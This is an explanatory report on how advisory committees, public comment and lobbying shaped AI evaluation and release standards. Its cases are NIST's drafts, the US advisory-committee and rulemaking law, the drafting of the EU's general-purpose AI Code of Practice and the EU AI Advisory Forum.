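# Stakeholder advisory committees and public comment in setting AI evaluation and release standards

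## How outsiders take part in setting AI standards, and how to tell whether it helps

An AI evaluation standard is a rule or guideline on how to test a model and report the results. A release standard is a rule or guideline on what a developer must show or do before making a model available. Both matter most for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time, which laws often define by the computing power used to train them. Government agencies, standards bodies and the developers themselves write these standards. Academics, small firms, unions and civil society groups (non-profits that speak for public interests such as rights, safety or consumers) often ask to take part, and sometimes do. It is harder to say whether their participation improves the standards, because there are only a few years of experience with it in AI. Regulators of drugs, air pollution and organ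 transplants have a much longer record of outside participation.

### What the standards look like and who writes them

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the US Department of Commerce, has produced a typical evaluation standard. In early 2026, its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) released a draft, NIST AI 800-2, on testing language models with automated benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks that software scores. The center was formerly the AI Safety Institute and had become CAISSI by November 2026. NIST's announcement, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, described the practices as voluntary, acknowledged that consistent ways of running valid and reproducible tests "are only beginning to emerge", and invited comments until 31 March 2026.

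A release standard is harder to find in published federal guidance. An earlier draft, NIST AI 800-1, comes close. The U.S. AI Safety Institute's *Guidelines* (2024) describe it as a set of best practices for developers of foundation models, large models that other products build on, to manage the risk that people will deliberately misuse the models to cause harm. It goes beyond how to run a test and covers what a developer should do about a danger. But it is guidance, and it doesn't give any official the power to hold back a model whose developer ignored it.

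Standards bodies are mostly private membership organisations whose committees agree on technical specifications that laws and contracts may later cite. Companies write much of the remaining AI standards themselves, and they usually choose the tests for their own systems. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) argues that safety claims about AI systems still rely entirely on evaluations that companies produce or on outside assessors they select. This is slightly overstated, because NIST has begun to grade models itself, on a platform that Kelley's *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (2026) described in July.

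### Committees, comments and mixed drafting groups

An advisory committee is a standing or temporary group of people from outside an agency who advise it. The committee can consider a problem before anyone has drafted a standard, and it makes recommendations that officials may accept or reject.

Notice and comment starts later, once a draft exists. The agency publishes its proposed rule, takes written comments from anyone, and answers the significant ones in the final rule. NIST has repeatedly used the first part of this procedure for its AI guidance, publishing drafts and taking comments. In November 2026, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) opened another draft to comment, on measuring uplift, the extra ability a person gains from using an AI system.

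In a mixed drafting group, company staff, academics and civil society groups write the text of a standard together, sometimes with officials. The agency then adopts, amends or rejects it. US agencies call one version of this process negotiated rulemaking.

A person may sit on a committee as a representative or as an expert. Representatives speak for an interest, such as small firms or consumers, while experts are chosen for their personal knowledge and owe the agency independent judgment. In the United States, different ethics rules apply to the two, according to an overview for Congress, *The Federal Advisory Committee Act (FACA)* (Stuessy and Marchsteiner, 2024). Experts normally become "special government employees", a status for people who work for the government no more than 130 days a year. They file financial disclosures and are bound by conflict-of-interest law. Representatives are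 not government employees, and agencies expect them to be biased and do not review them for conflicts.

To save time, an agency may therefore be tempted to label an expert a representative, who does not have to file disclosure forms. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, raised this problem in *Federal Advisory Committees* (2004). In response, the government's ethics office told agencies that a field of expertise does not count as a group to represent, and that using the label to avoid disclosure forms was improper. Two other GAO proposals failed. One would have required agencies to ask representatives about private interests, such as patents and shareholdings, beyond the interest they openly represented. The ethics office answered that it had no authority over people who are not government employees. The other would have required each committee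 report to state whether it contained independent advice or a consensus among stakeholders.

### The US rules on committees

Congress passed the Federal Advisory Committee Act in 1972 partly out of concern that special interests had too much influence over federal decision makers, according to later GAO testimony. The current text, in the U.S. Code's *Federal Advisory Committees* (2023), requires membership to be "fairly balanced in terms of the points of view represented" and the committee's work. Meetings must be announced in advance in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, and anyone interested may attend or file a statement, subject to reasonable rules. The public may inspect the committee's minutes, drafts and working papers. An agency head can close part of a meeting only by giving reasons in writing. A federal official attends every session and may adjourn it.

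The General Services Administration (GSA), which oversees federal advisory committees, rewrote the detailed regulations for them as part of a deregulation drive. Its *Federal Management Regulation* (2025) took effect on the day it was published in December 2025. The minimum notice for a meeting is now seven days, down from 15 when Stuessy and Marchsteiner described the system. Under the regulations in the eCFR's *Federal Advisory Committee Management* (2025), agencies seeking a balanced membership "should" consider which groups a recommendation might affect and then search widely for members. The regulations contain no formula for dividing the seats, and litigants have gone to court over what fair balance means.

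The Act does not cover much of the advice agencies receive. The regulations in the eCFR exclude meetings where officials collect individual opinions without seeking a group recommendation, meetings where trade associations or advocacy groups present views they already hold, and sessions where an agency helps the private sector develop guidance for its own use. Most subcommittees are also exempt, provided they report only to a parent committee that deliberates on what they submit. The Supreme Court also read the Act narrowly in *Public Citizen v. Department of Justice* (1989), holding that it did not apply when the Justice Department consulted an American Bar Association committee about potential judges. An agency could therefore talk to four AI developers one at a time, or help their trade association draft a testing code, without inviting anyone else.

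The Act is also weak on what happens after a committee makes its recommendations. Officials alone decide whether to follow them, and in general they need not explain a rejection. The exception is for committees that advise the President. Within a year of such a committee's public report, the President or a delegate must tell Congress either what action is proposed or why there will be none. Practice varies for other committees. GAO's *Federal Advisory Committees* (2020) examined 11 committees, nine of which made recommendations to agencies. Eight of the nine tried to track the agency's response, but many did not put that information fully online. The sample was small, and GAO did not intend it to represent the nearly 960 committees then in existence, but it suggests that anyone trying to trace a committee's influence will often lack the records.

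### The US rules on comments

Section 553 of title 5 of the US Code, part of the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, governs notice and comment. The National Archives' *Administrative Procedure Act* requires an agency to publish either the terms of a proposed rule or a description of the issues, and to let interested persons submit "written data, views, or arguments". The newer version on OpenJurist also requires a link to a plain-language summary of at most 100 words. After considering the comments, the agency must include in the final rule a "concise general statement" of its basis and purpose. A binding rule normally takes effect at least 30 days after publication.

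Section 553 requires little of agencies. It sets no minimum comment period, and courts have derived the duty to answer significant comments from the statute's sparse wording. Its broad exemptions cover military and foreign affairs functions, grants and contracts, general statements of policy, and any case in which the agency finds good cause to skip the procedure.

The exemption for policy statements probably matters most for AI. Voluntary guidance such as NIST AI 800-2 binds nobody, so section 553 almost certainly does not oblige NIST to consult on it. NIST asks for comments voluntarily, and a commenter whose point it drops without explanation has little ground for complaint under the statute.

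### Reasons to expect better standards, and worse ones

A main argument for consultation is that the people who build AI models, attack them, buy them and are harmed by their mistakes each know things that an agency's staff do not. For example, Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) gave NIST its researchers' recent findings on the reliability of AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks in several steps with little supervision. Outside readers can also catch errors, such as a mistake in a scoring formula or a test that needs equipment half the laboratories lack. These are much easier to fix in a draft than after companies have built their procedures around the text.

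Groups with rival interests can also check each other. A developer has good reason to tell an agency that a test costs too much, and much less reason to mention a harm that the test misses. Civil society groups have roughly the opposite incentives. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC, 2026) joined 17 other organisations in a comment on NIST AI 800-2 that welcomed the effort but asked for explicit civil rights requirements and for benchmarks specific to fields such as housing and lending. An agency that hears from both sides can take each side's incentives into account. This works only if both sides comment, and studies of who comments on federal rules give some reason to doubt that they do.

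Participation can also make a standard worse. Capture means steering a regulator or committee toward the interests of those it is meant to regulate. AI testing is highly vulnerable to capture because the people who know most about frontier models tend to work for the companies that sell them. If the agency excluded these experts, it would lose much of the knowledge it was looking for.

The delay caused by public comment is easier to see. NIST AI 200-2, a draft framework for organisations that want to build their own AI evaluations, was open for comment for about eight weeks, from early August to 6 October 2026, according to ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026). That was one round, before any redrafting. NIST AI 800-1 needed a second draft, which was open for comment until March 2025. Eight weeks is not long for regulators, but a test designed for one generation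 of models may not be final until the next is out.

Another risk is that a mixed group working by consensus will settle on text weak enough for every member to accept. Each member has something close to a veto, so the quickest way to agree is to delete a numerical requirement or change "must test" to "should consider testing". This prediction is based on how consensus works, not on findings about AI, and a strong chair or a majority vote would reduce the risk.

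Test content can also leak. If the questions circulate among committee members or commenters, they may end up in a model's training data, which would raise its score without changing its abilities. Papers on tests for biological or cyber misuse could help someone who wants to cause harm. An agency can publish the method and keep the questions secret, and the NIST platform that Kelley reported on grades models with exclusive data. Secrecy, however, prevents outsiders from checking the questions for mistakes.

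### Legitimacy, quality and what to measure

Some arguments for participation do not depend on it improving the standards. One is legitimacy, since people who must live with a rule have more reason to accept it as fair if they had a chance to speak, even if the rule did not change. Legitimacy was a goal of federal rulemaking procedure from the start. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Attorney General's Manual on the Administrative Procedure Act* (1947) states that the procedure's general purpose is to guarantee the public an opportunity to participate.

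Writers on AI often fail to distinguish the two benefits, quality and legitimacy. *Stakeholder Participation for Responsible AI Development* (Kallina, Bohné and Singh, 2025) lists five expected benefits of involving stakeholders, drawn from 56 guidance documents by 29 organisations. Anticipating risks better and understanding a system's social setting better concern quality. Rebalancing decision power and building trust have more to do with legitimacy, while public scrutiny could serve either. The researchers also surveyed 130 AI practitioners and interviewed ten, and found that companies mostly involve stakeholders for commercial reasons such as customer value and compliance. The study covered product development, not standard-setting, so for standard-setting it serves only as a warning that participation may not deliver what its advocates expect.

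Quality needs a definition of its own. A good standard passes four tests:

- Its tests measure what they claim to measure. A benchmark of exam questions on medicine, for example, may reveal little about how a model treats a confused patient.
- It covers the serious risks, including those that no well-funded party has an interest in raising.
- Testers can carry it out with the staff, time and access to models that they really have.
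- It holds up over time, as models improve and developers learn what the tests reward.

A change can help on one count and hurt on another, so a verdict on quality usually involves some weighing.

Research on participation has to measure access, influence and quality separately. Access means whom the agency heard from, which membership lists and comment files record fairly well. Influence means whether the text changed as a result. Comparing the draft with the final version gives some evidence of this, but the agency may have planned a change anyway, and the comparison misses the influence of a company that shaped the draft in private meetings. Quality means whether the change made the standard better. Judging quality requires evidence from outside the consultation, such as whether the tests later predicted real failures.

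An invented example shows how far these can diverge. Suppose an agency proposes the following clause:

> Before release, the developer shall test whether access to the model helps people without scientific training complete a harmless laboratory task that resembles a step in making a biological weapon, and shall report the result.

A developer comments that the clause is vague, since it gives no number of participants, and that laboratory trials are slow. The agency agrees, and the final text reads:

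> Before release, the developer shall test the model on at least 500 multiple-choice questions about laboratory biology and report the percentage it answers correctly.

The developer had access, and its influence was very large, since almost none of the clause's original substance survived. The new clause is cheaper to follow, and two laboratories using the same questions could compare their scores. But it no longer measures what the agency wanted to know. A model could score 95% and be no use to a novice in the lab, or score 60% and be very good at guiding one through the procedure. The clause will also become less useful over time, because once every new model scores close to 100%, the scores will no longer distinguish them. A different comment could have addressed the same complaint about vagueness by proposing a test with 100 participants, half with the model and half with only an internet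 search. That version would cost more and take longer, but it would still test whether the model helps.

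## The EU Code of Practice for general-purpose AI

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is a set of voluntary commitments for companies whose AI models can perform many different tasks. Thirteen independent experts wrote it between September 2024 and July 2025, while about 1,000 participants from industry, universities and civil society commented. For the most capable models, it is both an evaluation and a release standard, because companies that sign agree to test for certain dangers and to decide in advance what level of risk would be unacceptable. The experts published three drafts before the final version, and some of Google's lobbying papers are public, so readers can compare changes to a clause with what each side wanted.

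### Article 56 and the value of signing

The EU's AI Act came into force on 1 August 2024. Article 53 sets duties for every provider of a general-purpose model, mainly on documentation and copyright. Under Article 55, providers of models with "systemic risk" must also evaluate these models, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft and attack. The Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities, and so belongs in this group, if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations.

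These articles are short and do not specify how many tests a company should run or who should run them. Article 56 therefore tells the AI Office, a unit of the European Commission, to encourage and facilitate codes of practice (Lacourt, 2024, *First draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*). The Code is meant to serve until European standards bodies finish formal technical standards.

Signing makes it easier for a company to show that it obeys the Act. The Commission promised signatories less paperwork and more legal certainty, according to Andrews, in *European Commission receives final version of General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. Signatories do not get a presumption of conformity, the legal assumption that whoever follows a standard has obeyed the law, as the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *The General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence Code of Practice* (2025) pointed out. A company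 that refuses to sign has the same legal duties, but it must design its own way of meeting them and show that this works as well. Nemitz and Oueslati (2025), in *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice*, argued that this takes a lot more effort. (Nemitz is a former Commission director, and Oueslati works on AI policy at The Future Society, a non-profit.)

### Who could speak, and when

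The AI Office chose the 13 chairs and vice-chairs for their expertise and independence, including an absence of financial interests. They included the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament, and they led four working groups. One group dealt with transparency and copyright, and the other three dealt with how to assess systemic risk, how to reduce it by technical means, and how companies should govern it. The chairs and vice-chairs did the writing and the participants only commented, so this was not quite a mixed drafting group.

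Every approved participant could attend the plenary, a meeting of all the participants that first took place online on 30 September 2024. They could also join working group meetings and send written comments on each draft. The time for comments varied:

| Draft | Published | Comments closed | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 14 November 2024 | 28 November 2024 | 14 |
| Second | 19 December 2024 | 15 January 2025 | 27 |
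| Third | 11 March 2025 | 30 March 2025 | 19 |

The 27 days for the second draft included Christmas and New Year.

*Coded for Privileged Access* (2025), by Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, gives the most detailed account of the meetings. The two groups, which campaign against corporate lobbying, interviewed insiders and studied lobbying papers, and published the report at the end of April, before the Code was final. According to their sources, participants in working group meetings had to submit questions beforehand on the polling platform Slido, where others voted for the ones they liked. The AI Office normally took the top ten, though it sometimes sidestepped controversial ones. Participants couldn't unmute themselves or write in a chat, and could respond to a speaker only with emojis.

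A filter like this is hard to avoid with hundreds of people on a call. But voting favours questions that many people share, and someone who has spotted a technical mistake in one clause may get very few votes. Organising support was also hard. Nicole Pfister Fetz of the European Writers' Council asked for a list of individual participants and never received one, so she wrote down the names she saw on screen and looked them up afterwards.

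Model providers had all these opportunities and also met the chairs and vice-chairs in dedicated workshops. The European Commission's public page on the process, *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, justified the workshops by calling providers the Code's "main addressees". The first took place on 23 October 2024, three weeks before the first draft appeared. The timetable put another round in the week of 20 January 2025, just after written comments on the second draft had closed, and a fourth in late March. The reported list of invited companies included 15 from the United States, nearly half the total, among them Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon, OpenAI and Anthropic. The Commission's announcement, *Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2024), promised to share the workshop minutes with all participants, but the campaign groups' sources said that this never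 happened.

Civil society groups had long asked for a workshop of their own. On 11 March 2025, the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2025) announced only that the chairs planned to hold one. The workshop took place after that draft, and Dinah van der Geest of Article 19, a free expression group, recalled the organisers saying that only minor changes were still possible.

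A Commission spokesperson told Kroet, in *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice*, that nobody had received "structural favouring" and that all participants had used the same channels. The second claim is hard to reconcile with the Commission's own page, which describes the provider workshops as an addition to the plenary. The difference in access may have widened toward the end. In June, Nemitz and Oueslati wrote that a few leading US companies had obtained bilateral meetings and exclusive access to the latest text, but their article is an opinion piece in favour of a strict Code and does not identify the meetings.

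Differences in staffing widened the gap in access. Many civil society groups had one or two people following the whole process, and an anonymous source at a non-profit told the campaign groups that the big technology firms had more policy staff than all the civil society organisations together. Nobody has published a headcount to support this, but Germany's public lobby register shows what one company submitted in one member state. The Lobbyregister's *Erarbeitung von Sicherheitsstandards für KI-Modelle und Sicherstellung von internationaler Harmonisierung* (2025) lists six papers on the Code that Google's German subsidiary sent to German ministries and members of parliament between October 2024 and February 2025. They run to 130 pages, 102 of them in a single document dated 15 January, the day comments on the second draft closed.

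The AI Office hired the consultancies Wavestone and Intellera and the Centre for European Policy Studies, a Brussels think tank, to support the process. Insiders told the campaign groups that these consultants prepared meetings and reviewed or summarised written comments for the drafters. Wavestone had won a Microsoft partner award in 2024, Accenture had bought Intellera, and the think tank counted Google, Meta and Microsoft among its paying corporate members. Kroet's *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code* reports that in May 2025 the campaign groups complained about conflicts of interest to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration in EU institutions. Christoph Demmke, a professor of public management, told the groups that such ties do not automatically amount to a conflict of interest. No one has shown that the consultants distorted a summary, but the chairs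 probably relied on the summaries quite a lot, since they had hundreds of submissions and a few weeks between drafts.

### How many took part

Accounts of how many stakeholders were involved range from about 350 to more than 1,000 because they count different things. The Commission reported nearly 1,000 participants at the opening plenary, all eligible respondents to its call. It has also cited "around 1000 stakeholders", once including member-state officials and foreign observers and once counting them separately. The campaign groups reported that over 1,000 stakeholders applied and that the AI Office approved nearly 400 organisations.

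These figures are consistent if the 1,000 are mostly people and the 400 are organisations, some of which sent several people. This is an inference, because the Commission never defined "stakeholder", but "participants" in an online meeting most naturally means people. The campaign groups' figure of 350 is also a count of organisations, which they reached by subtracting the companies invited to the provider workshops.

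The AI Office received 427 submissions to a consultation that closed in September 2024, before drafting began, and 354 responses to its survey on the first draft. These figures count documents, each of which could come from a person or an organisation. If 1,000 people could answer the survey, about a third at most did so, although many organisations probably sent one reply for several staff.

### Illegal discrimination as a systemic risk

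The *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (November 2024), by Oliver, Peukert, Samwald and their fellow chairs and vice-chairs, listed large-scale illegal discrimination among the risks that every signatory had to treat as systemic. The others included cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and loss of control over AI. An example of such discrimination would be a model that many employers use to sort job applications and that marks down one ethnic group. The Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), an advocacy group, wanted a wider entry covering all large-scale violations of fundamental rights.

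The *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) kept discrimination on the compulsory list but excluded deliberate misuse of a model. It listed "additional risks for consideration" separately, including privacy violations and other harms to fundamental rights. The first draft already had a weaker tier of risks, in its provision that signatories "may" identify further risks, although the campaign groups blamed the second draft for creating one. The second draft was slightly stricter because it committed signatories to considering the additional risks.

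In March 2025, the third draft moved illegal discrimination from the compulsory list of risks to a group for "potential consideration". Companies had to check for it only if it was reasonably foreseeable and specific to the model's high-impact capabilities. According to Corporate Europe Observatory, Google and Microsoft had both asked for this change, in identical wording, in confidential papers to member states. Civil society groups protested, as did the lawmakers who had steered the Act through the European Parliament. De La Feld (2025), in *Key part of EU AI law under attack from hi-tech industry*, reported that Reporters Without Borders left the process and complained of industry's "exorbitant weight".

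The final Code kept the change. Its compulsory list has four entries: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. Signatories must also look for other systemic risks, including risks to fundamental rights. A company therefore can't ignore discrimination, but after assessing it, the company can conclude that its model poses no systemic risk of this kind.

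There was a legal case for the change, because the Act defines a systemic risk as one "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models, and a crude model can discriminate just as easily as an advanced one. The digital rights group CDT criticised this reading in *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025), arguing that the most capable models are likely to underlie many applications and so amplify existing risks by their scale. The Act also mentions harmful bias and discrimination when it refers to international work on these risks. Both readings are tenable, but the standard's coverage got worse, because a bias built into a widely used model spreads to products whose makers may be unable to detect it.

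### Outside evaluation of models

The first draft required signatories to ensure "sufficient independent expert testing before deployment". The drafters asked participants when such testing would be counterproductive and who would be qualified to do it.

The drafters summarised the conflicting answers in the second draft. Providers argued that there were still too few competent outside assessors, that compulsory assessment could become a system of official pre-approval, and that it might be needlessly burdensome. Some respondents wanted the commitment to be entirely voluntary, while others called for stricter and mandatory testing. People on all sides asked for more detail on what makes an assessor adequate.

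The drafters settled on requiring a company to use outside assessors for a given risk if it could not show that its model added nothing to the danger from models already on sale, or if it lacked the expertise to assess the risk itself. If it searched in good faith and found nobody qualified, it could rely on its own assessment and explain why. It could also disagree with the assessors' conclusions if it recorded the disagreement. The draft required assessors to have relevant expertise, information security and independence from the company.

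Google continued to object to mandatory third-party assessments. Its *Summary of the AI Act Code of Practice* (2025), a two-page paper for the German finance ministry, argued that they could expose intellectual property and create bottlenecks. Its *AI Act Code of Practice* (2025), a one-page version in German for members of parliament, described compulsory outside assessments "at every development step". This would have misled a member who read only that page, because the second draft required outside assessment before release only for some risks, and its checks after release were exploratory.

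Against Google's wishes, the third draft made outside assessment before release the general rule, with exceptions, and the final Code kept that approach. Outside evaluators must test a model in addition to the company's own staff, unless the model is at least about as safe as a suitable existing model or the company cannot find anyone qualified despite an early search. In practice, this is close to the December 2024 compromise. It requires less than the first draft seemed to promise, but much more than the voluntary commitment some had wanted.

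The compromise probably made the clause easier to carry out, since "sufficient" testing by unspecified experts would have been hard to enforce. The exception for companies that find no evaluator is a weak point, because the company does the searching and benefits if the search fails.

### Copyright checks on data

AI developers get some of their training data by crawling, or automatically collecting web pages, and some from organisations that have already compiled a dataset. The first draft asked signatories to carry out "reasonable copyright due diligence" before signing a contract for such a dataset.

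The second draft was more specific. Companies would make reasonable efforts to obtain assurances about a private dataset's copyright status and to check whether those assurances were plausible. Without adequate assurances, they would examine the dataset's description and a random sample of its contents, but would not have to check every work.

Writers and publishers wanted the code to require much more. The European Writers' Council called for a list of every title used in training, because authors who do not know whether a company used their book cannot file a complaint. Google and Microsoft objected that the draft reversed the burden of proof by making companies demonstrate compliance. An anonymous source at a non-profit said that industry fought harder over copyright than over outside evaluation.

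In the third draft, due diligence became "reasonable efforts to obtain adequate information". Corporate Europe Observatory presented this as part of a general slide from firm duties to "reasonable efforts". But the title of the second draft's measure already included those words, and when Google demanded a "reasonable efforts" standard in a February 2025 paper, that draft largely contained one. The change that benefited companies was the removal of the plausibility check and the random sample, which made up most of the work the measure required.

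The final Code has no separate measure on third-party datasets. *The European Union's AI code of practice* (Marcelin and Apraxine, 2025), a briefing from the European Parliament's research service, lists five copyright measures: a copyright policy, lawful access when crawling, respect for authors' opt-outs, limits on infringing output, and a contact point for complaints. The commitments on access and opt-outs apply when a company crawls the web or has someone crawl it on its behalf. A signatory that buys a ready-made dataset is still subject to copyright law, but the Code no longer commits it to asking the seller where the material came from. On this point, the final version moved further toward the companies than the third draft had.

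### Did the companies weaken the Code?

The campaign groups claimed that the companies had better access and used it to weaken the Code. They were largely right about access, and the Commission's own description supports them. It is harder to establish that the companies used this access to weaken the Code, because the drafters may have had other reasons for making changes that the companies wanted.

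Several factors may explain the treatment of discrimination. In a December 2024 note in the second draft, the AI Office warned that the list of systemic risks might fit better in official guidelines, because the definition had to be the same for all providers, including those that never signed the Code. Officials were therefore already uneasy about the list two months before Google sent its short papers to Berlin. The public two-page paper doesn't mention discrimination, and asks for the list to include only risks that developers can reduce at the level of the model. There was also outside political pressure, as the Commission had turned toward deregulation and the US government had sent it a letter opposing the Code.

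The Google and Microsoft papers use identical wording, so the companies were working from a common text, perhaps one from a trade association. The chairs may still have adopted the position for other reasons.

Matching changes in a draft to lobbying papers also creates a selection problem, because a search through a large set of papers will nearly always turn up a similar request. A fairer test would list everything the companies asked for and count the refusals too. Google asked for an end to compulsory third-party assessment and did not get it. When the final text appeared, CCIA Europe's *AI Act* (2025), a statement from a technology trade association, still called the text a disproportionate burden. This is weak evidence, since a trade association has reason to complain about any binding text and most voluntary ones, but it doesn't suggest that the companies got everything they wanted.

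The best evidence that feedback influenced the code is in the second draft, where the drafters explained many of their changes. They described the new clause on outside assessment as a direct response to feedback and set out the providers' concerns. Companies certainly affected that clause, and the groups demanding mandatory tests probably helped keep it from becoming voluntary.

The code's first draft required a company's safety report to match the documents it used internally when deciding on a release. Some respondents warned that legal departments might then insist on approving any research into systemic risks before staff could begin it. The drafters dropped the rule and instead asked companies to explain their decisions. The change lightened the companies' duties, but it also improved the code, because a rule that discouraged staff from looking for dangers would have defeated its purpose.

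Google responded to complaints about access by arguing that providers were the ones at a disadvantage. In a January 2025 meeting with the Commission, it complained that other stakeholders "heavily outweighed" model developers. This was true by headcount, since little more than 30 companies were on the workshop list and nearly 400 organisations took part overall. But providers also had private sessions with the people writing the text, so being outnumbered mattered much less than it would in a vote.

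The better argument for the workshops is that providers have inside knowledge, such as how release decisions are really made. Jimmy Farrell of the think tank Pour Demain thought the arrangement could be seen as a compromise, since the Act did not require civil society to be included at all. But the chairs could have drawn on the companies' knowledge and still circulated the minutes, so that others could check what the companies had told them. The argument from inside knowledge is also weaker for copyright and discrimination, where authors and anti-discrimination groups have their own expertise.

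The companies probably helped to weaken the clauses on discrimination and copyright. They won an early compromise on outside evaluation but then failed to change it.

### The threat not to sign

Companies could also refuse to sign, which gave them power that no civil society group could match, because a voluntary code without the main developers would have looked like a failure. By early 2025 Meta's chief lobbyist was saying that the company would not sign without significant changes. Google also cast doubt on its participation. A civil society representative told the campaign groups that the Code would be "a joke" without the companies' signatures, and that the drafters therefore wanted to give them enough to sign.

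The companies' threat not to sign worked because some people in Brussels had come to judge the Code by its signatures, as Nemitz and Oueslati complained. The threat was legally weaker than it looked, because refusing to sign does not exempt a company from the Act. The Commission could also have approved the Code through an implementing act, giving it general validity across the EU whether or not the companies agreed. Civil society groups had no leverage except leaving. Some stayed because they feared the text would be weaker without them, even though their presence lent the process legitimacy.

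The Commission published the final Code on 10 July 2025, more than two months after the Act's deadline and about three weeks before the duties for general-purpose models began to apply. The next day, Agence Europe's *Following publication of code of practice on AI models, sector's major players* reported that Google, Meta and OpenAI were still undecided or studying the text. The chronology in *General-Purpose AI Code Of Practice (Working Groups 2, 3)* lists Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral AI as having committed to sign by 30 July, and Meta as having refused. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, so it had to show by other means that it met the Act's rules on transparency and copyright.

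Meta's refusal to sign makes it unlikely that the drafters gave the companies everything they wanted. The other companies' signatures do not prove that the Code is undemanding, because those companies had to obey the Act anyway and signing was the easier way to show that they did.

### The Code in use

Industry's first reactions concerned how easily companies could implement the Code. Bitkom (2025), a German digital industry association, found the final text simpler than the early drafts and closer to the Act, and so easier to apply, but considered its testing duties too broad and vague. By Bitkom's account, the months of comments had made the Code more practical, though Bitkom represents the companies that have to do the testing.

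There is much less evidence on whether the tests find real dangers. The Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models only since August 2026, and four months is too short a time to judge. Companies send their safety reports to the AI Office, and the second draft already allowed companies to redact sensitive commercial information from the public versions. Outsiders will therefore find it hard to compare a company's predictions with what its model later did.

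The clearest sign of a defect so far concerns energy. A member of the European Parliament noticed that the Act requires providers to keep up-to-date information on their models' energy use, including during development, while the Code seemed to exempt them in certain circumstances. The Commission replied that it could judge only whether the Code as a whole was adequate, not assess single elements. The European Ombudswoman then opened an inquiry. The European Ombudsman's *Ombudswoman asks Commission for clarity on guidelines assisting AI Act implementation* reports that she asked the Commission to address the discrepancy, clarify that claim, and meet by 20 March 2026. The inquiry was still open when The Brussels Times' *Complaints to EU Ombudsman surge as AI chatbots reshape watchdog's role* reported on her work that spring.

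Google's paper of February 2025 had called detailed disclosure of energy use disproportionate. The result again matches a request, but this is no stronger evidence of influence than the other matches. It is better evidence of the Code's quality, because a company could follow the Code faithfully and still fall short of the law it is meant to help companies obey. If the Commission is right about its powers, it cannot correct that clause by itself, and the mistake will remain until someone revises the Code.

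## The EU's AI Advisory Forum and technical standards committee

The Code of Practice was a single drafting exercise, but the EU also consults outsiders on AI through standing bodies. An Advisory Forum of companies, academics and civil society groups advises on how to apply the AI Act. A committee of the European standards organisations writes detailed technical rules for high-risk AI systems, such as software that sorts job applications. The committee's text can have legal effect, and the public knows far less about its members than about the Forum's.

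### The High-Level Expert Group

The European Commission assembled its first large advisory group on AI, the High-Level Expert Group on AI, in June 2018. Pekka Ala-Pietilä, a former president of Nokia, chaired the group, whose 52 members came from companies, universities and civil society. It published ethics guidelines in April 2019 and finished its work in 2020.

One member, the philosopher Thomas Metzinger, attacked the guidelines as soon as they appeared. He had helped draft a list of "red lines", uses of AI that Europe should never allow, such as autonomous lethal weapons and government scoring of citizens. He wrote in the newspaper *Der Tagesspiegel* that Ala-Pietilä had asked him to drop the phrase "non-negotiable", and that industry members had then insisted on removing the term "red lines". The published text used the phrase "critical concerns" instead.

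Metzinger gave only his own side, but the wording did change. Two months later, however, the same group recommended banning mass scoring of individuals, and the AI Act later prohibited social scoring. The guidelines alone are therefore an incomplete measure of the group's influence.

### What Article 67 requires

The Advisory Forum has a firmer legal basis. The European Commission's *Article 67* page gives the official text, which requires the membership to balance commercial and non-commercial interests and, among commercial members, small and larger firms. Like the US law on advisory committees, it gives no formula for that balance, and the Commission picks the members. Five bodies have permanent seats: the EU's Fundamental Rights Agency, its cybersecurity agency ENISA, and the three European standards organisations, CEN, CENELEC and ETSI.

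The Forum elects two co-chairs, adopts its own rules of procedure and must meet at least twice a year. It may prepare opinions and recommendations at the request of the Commission or the AI Board, which is made up of member state representatives. Article 67 has no provision for opinions on the Forum's own initiative, so the Commission and the Board have a lot of control over what it discusses.

The article does not require the Commission to follow the Forum's advice, respond to it or explain why it rejected it. The Forum must publish an annual report on its activities, which may become the main record for comparing its advice with the Commission's decisions.

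### Nine months without a Forum

The call for members of the Advisory Forum closed in September 2025. By the following April the AI Office had still not announced a result, and 30 organisations and five individuals complained to it in a letter published by the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL, 2026). They wrote that, without the Forum, many discussions about applying the Act took place mainly between the AI Office and the AI Board, and that groups needed contacts, inside knowledge and closeness to Brussels to contribute.

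The European Commission appointed the Forum's members on 1 June 2026. It chose 174 from more than 700 applications, according to its page on the Forum. ECNL counted 36 members from organisations registered as non-profit and concluded that only a fifth of the seats had gone to groups working for rights and the public interest (*Four things to know about the EU AI Act Advisory Forum*, 2026).

That figure is a rough guide to balance, because trade associations can also be non-profits, and academics belong on the non-commercial side of Article 67 but are not counted in the 36. Commercial interests are still strongly represented. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral AI all have seats, as Lupa.cz's *Česko bude mít hlas v poradním orgánu Unie k AI Actu* reported. Industry associations such as DigitalEurope also have seats, so a large company may be able to speak through both its own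 seat and an association's.

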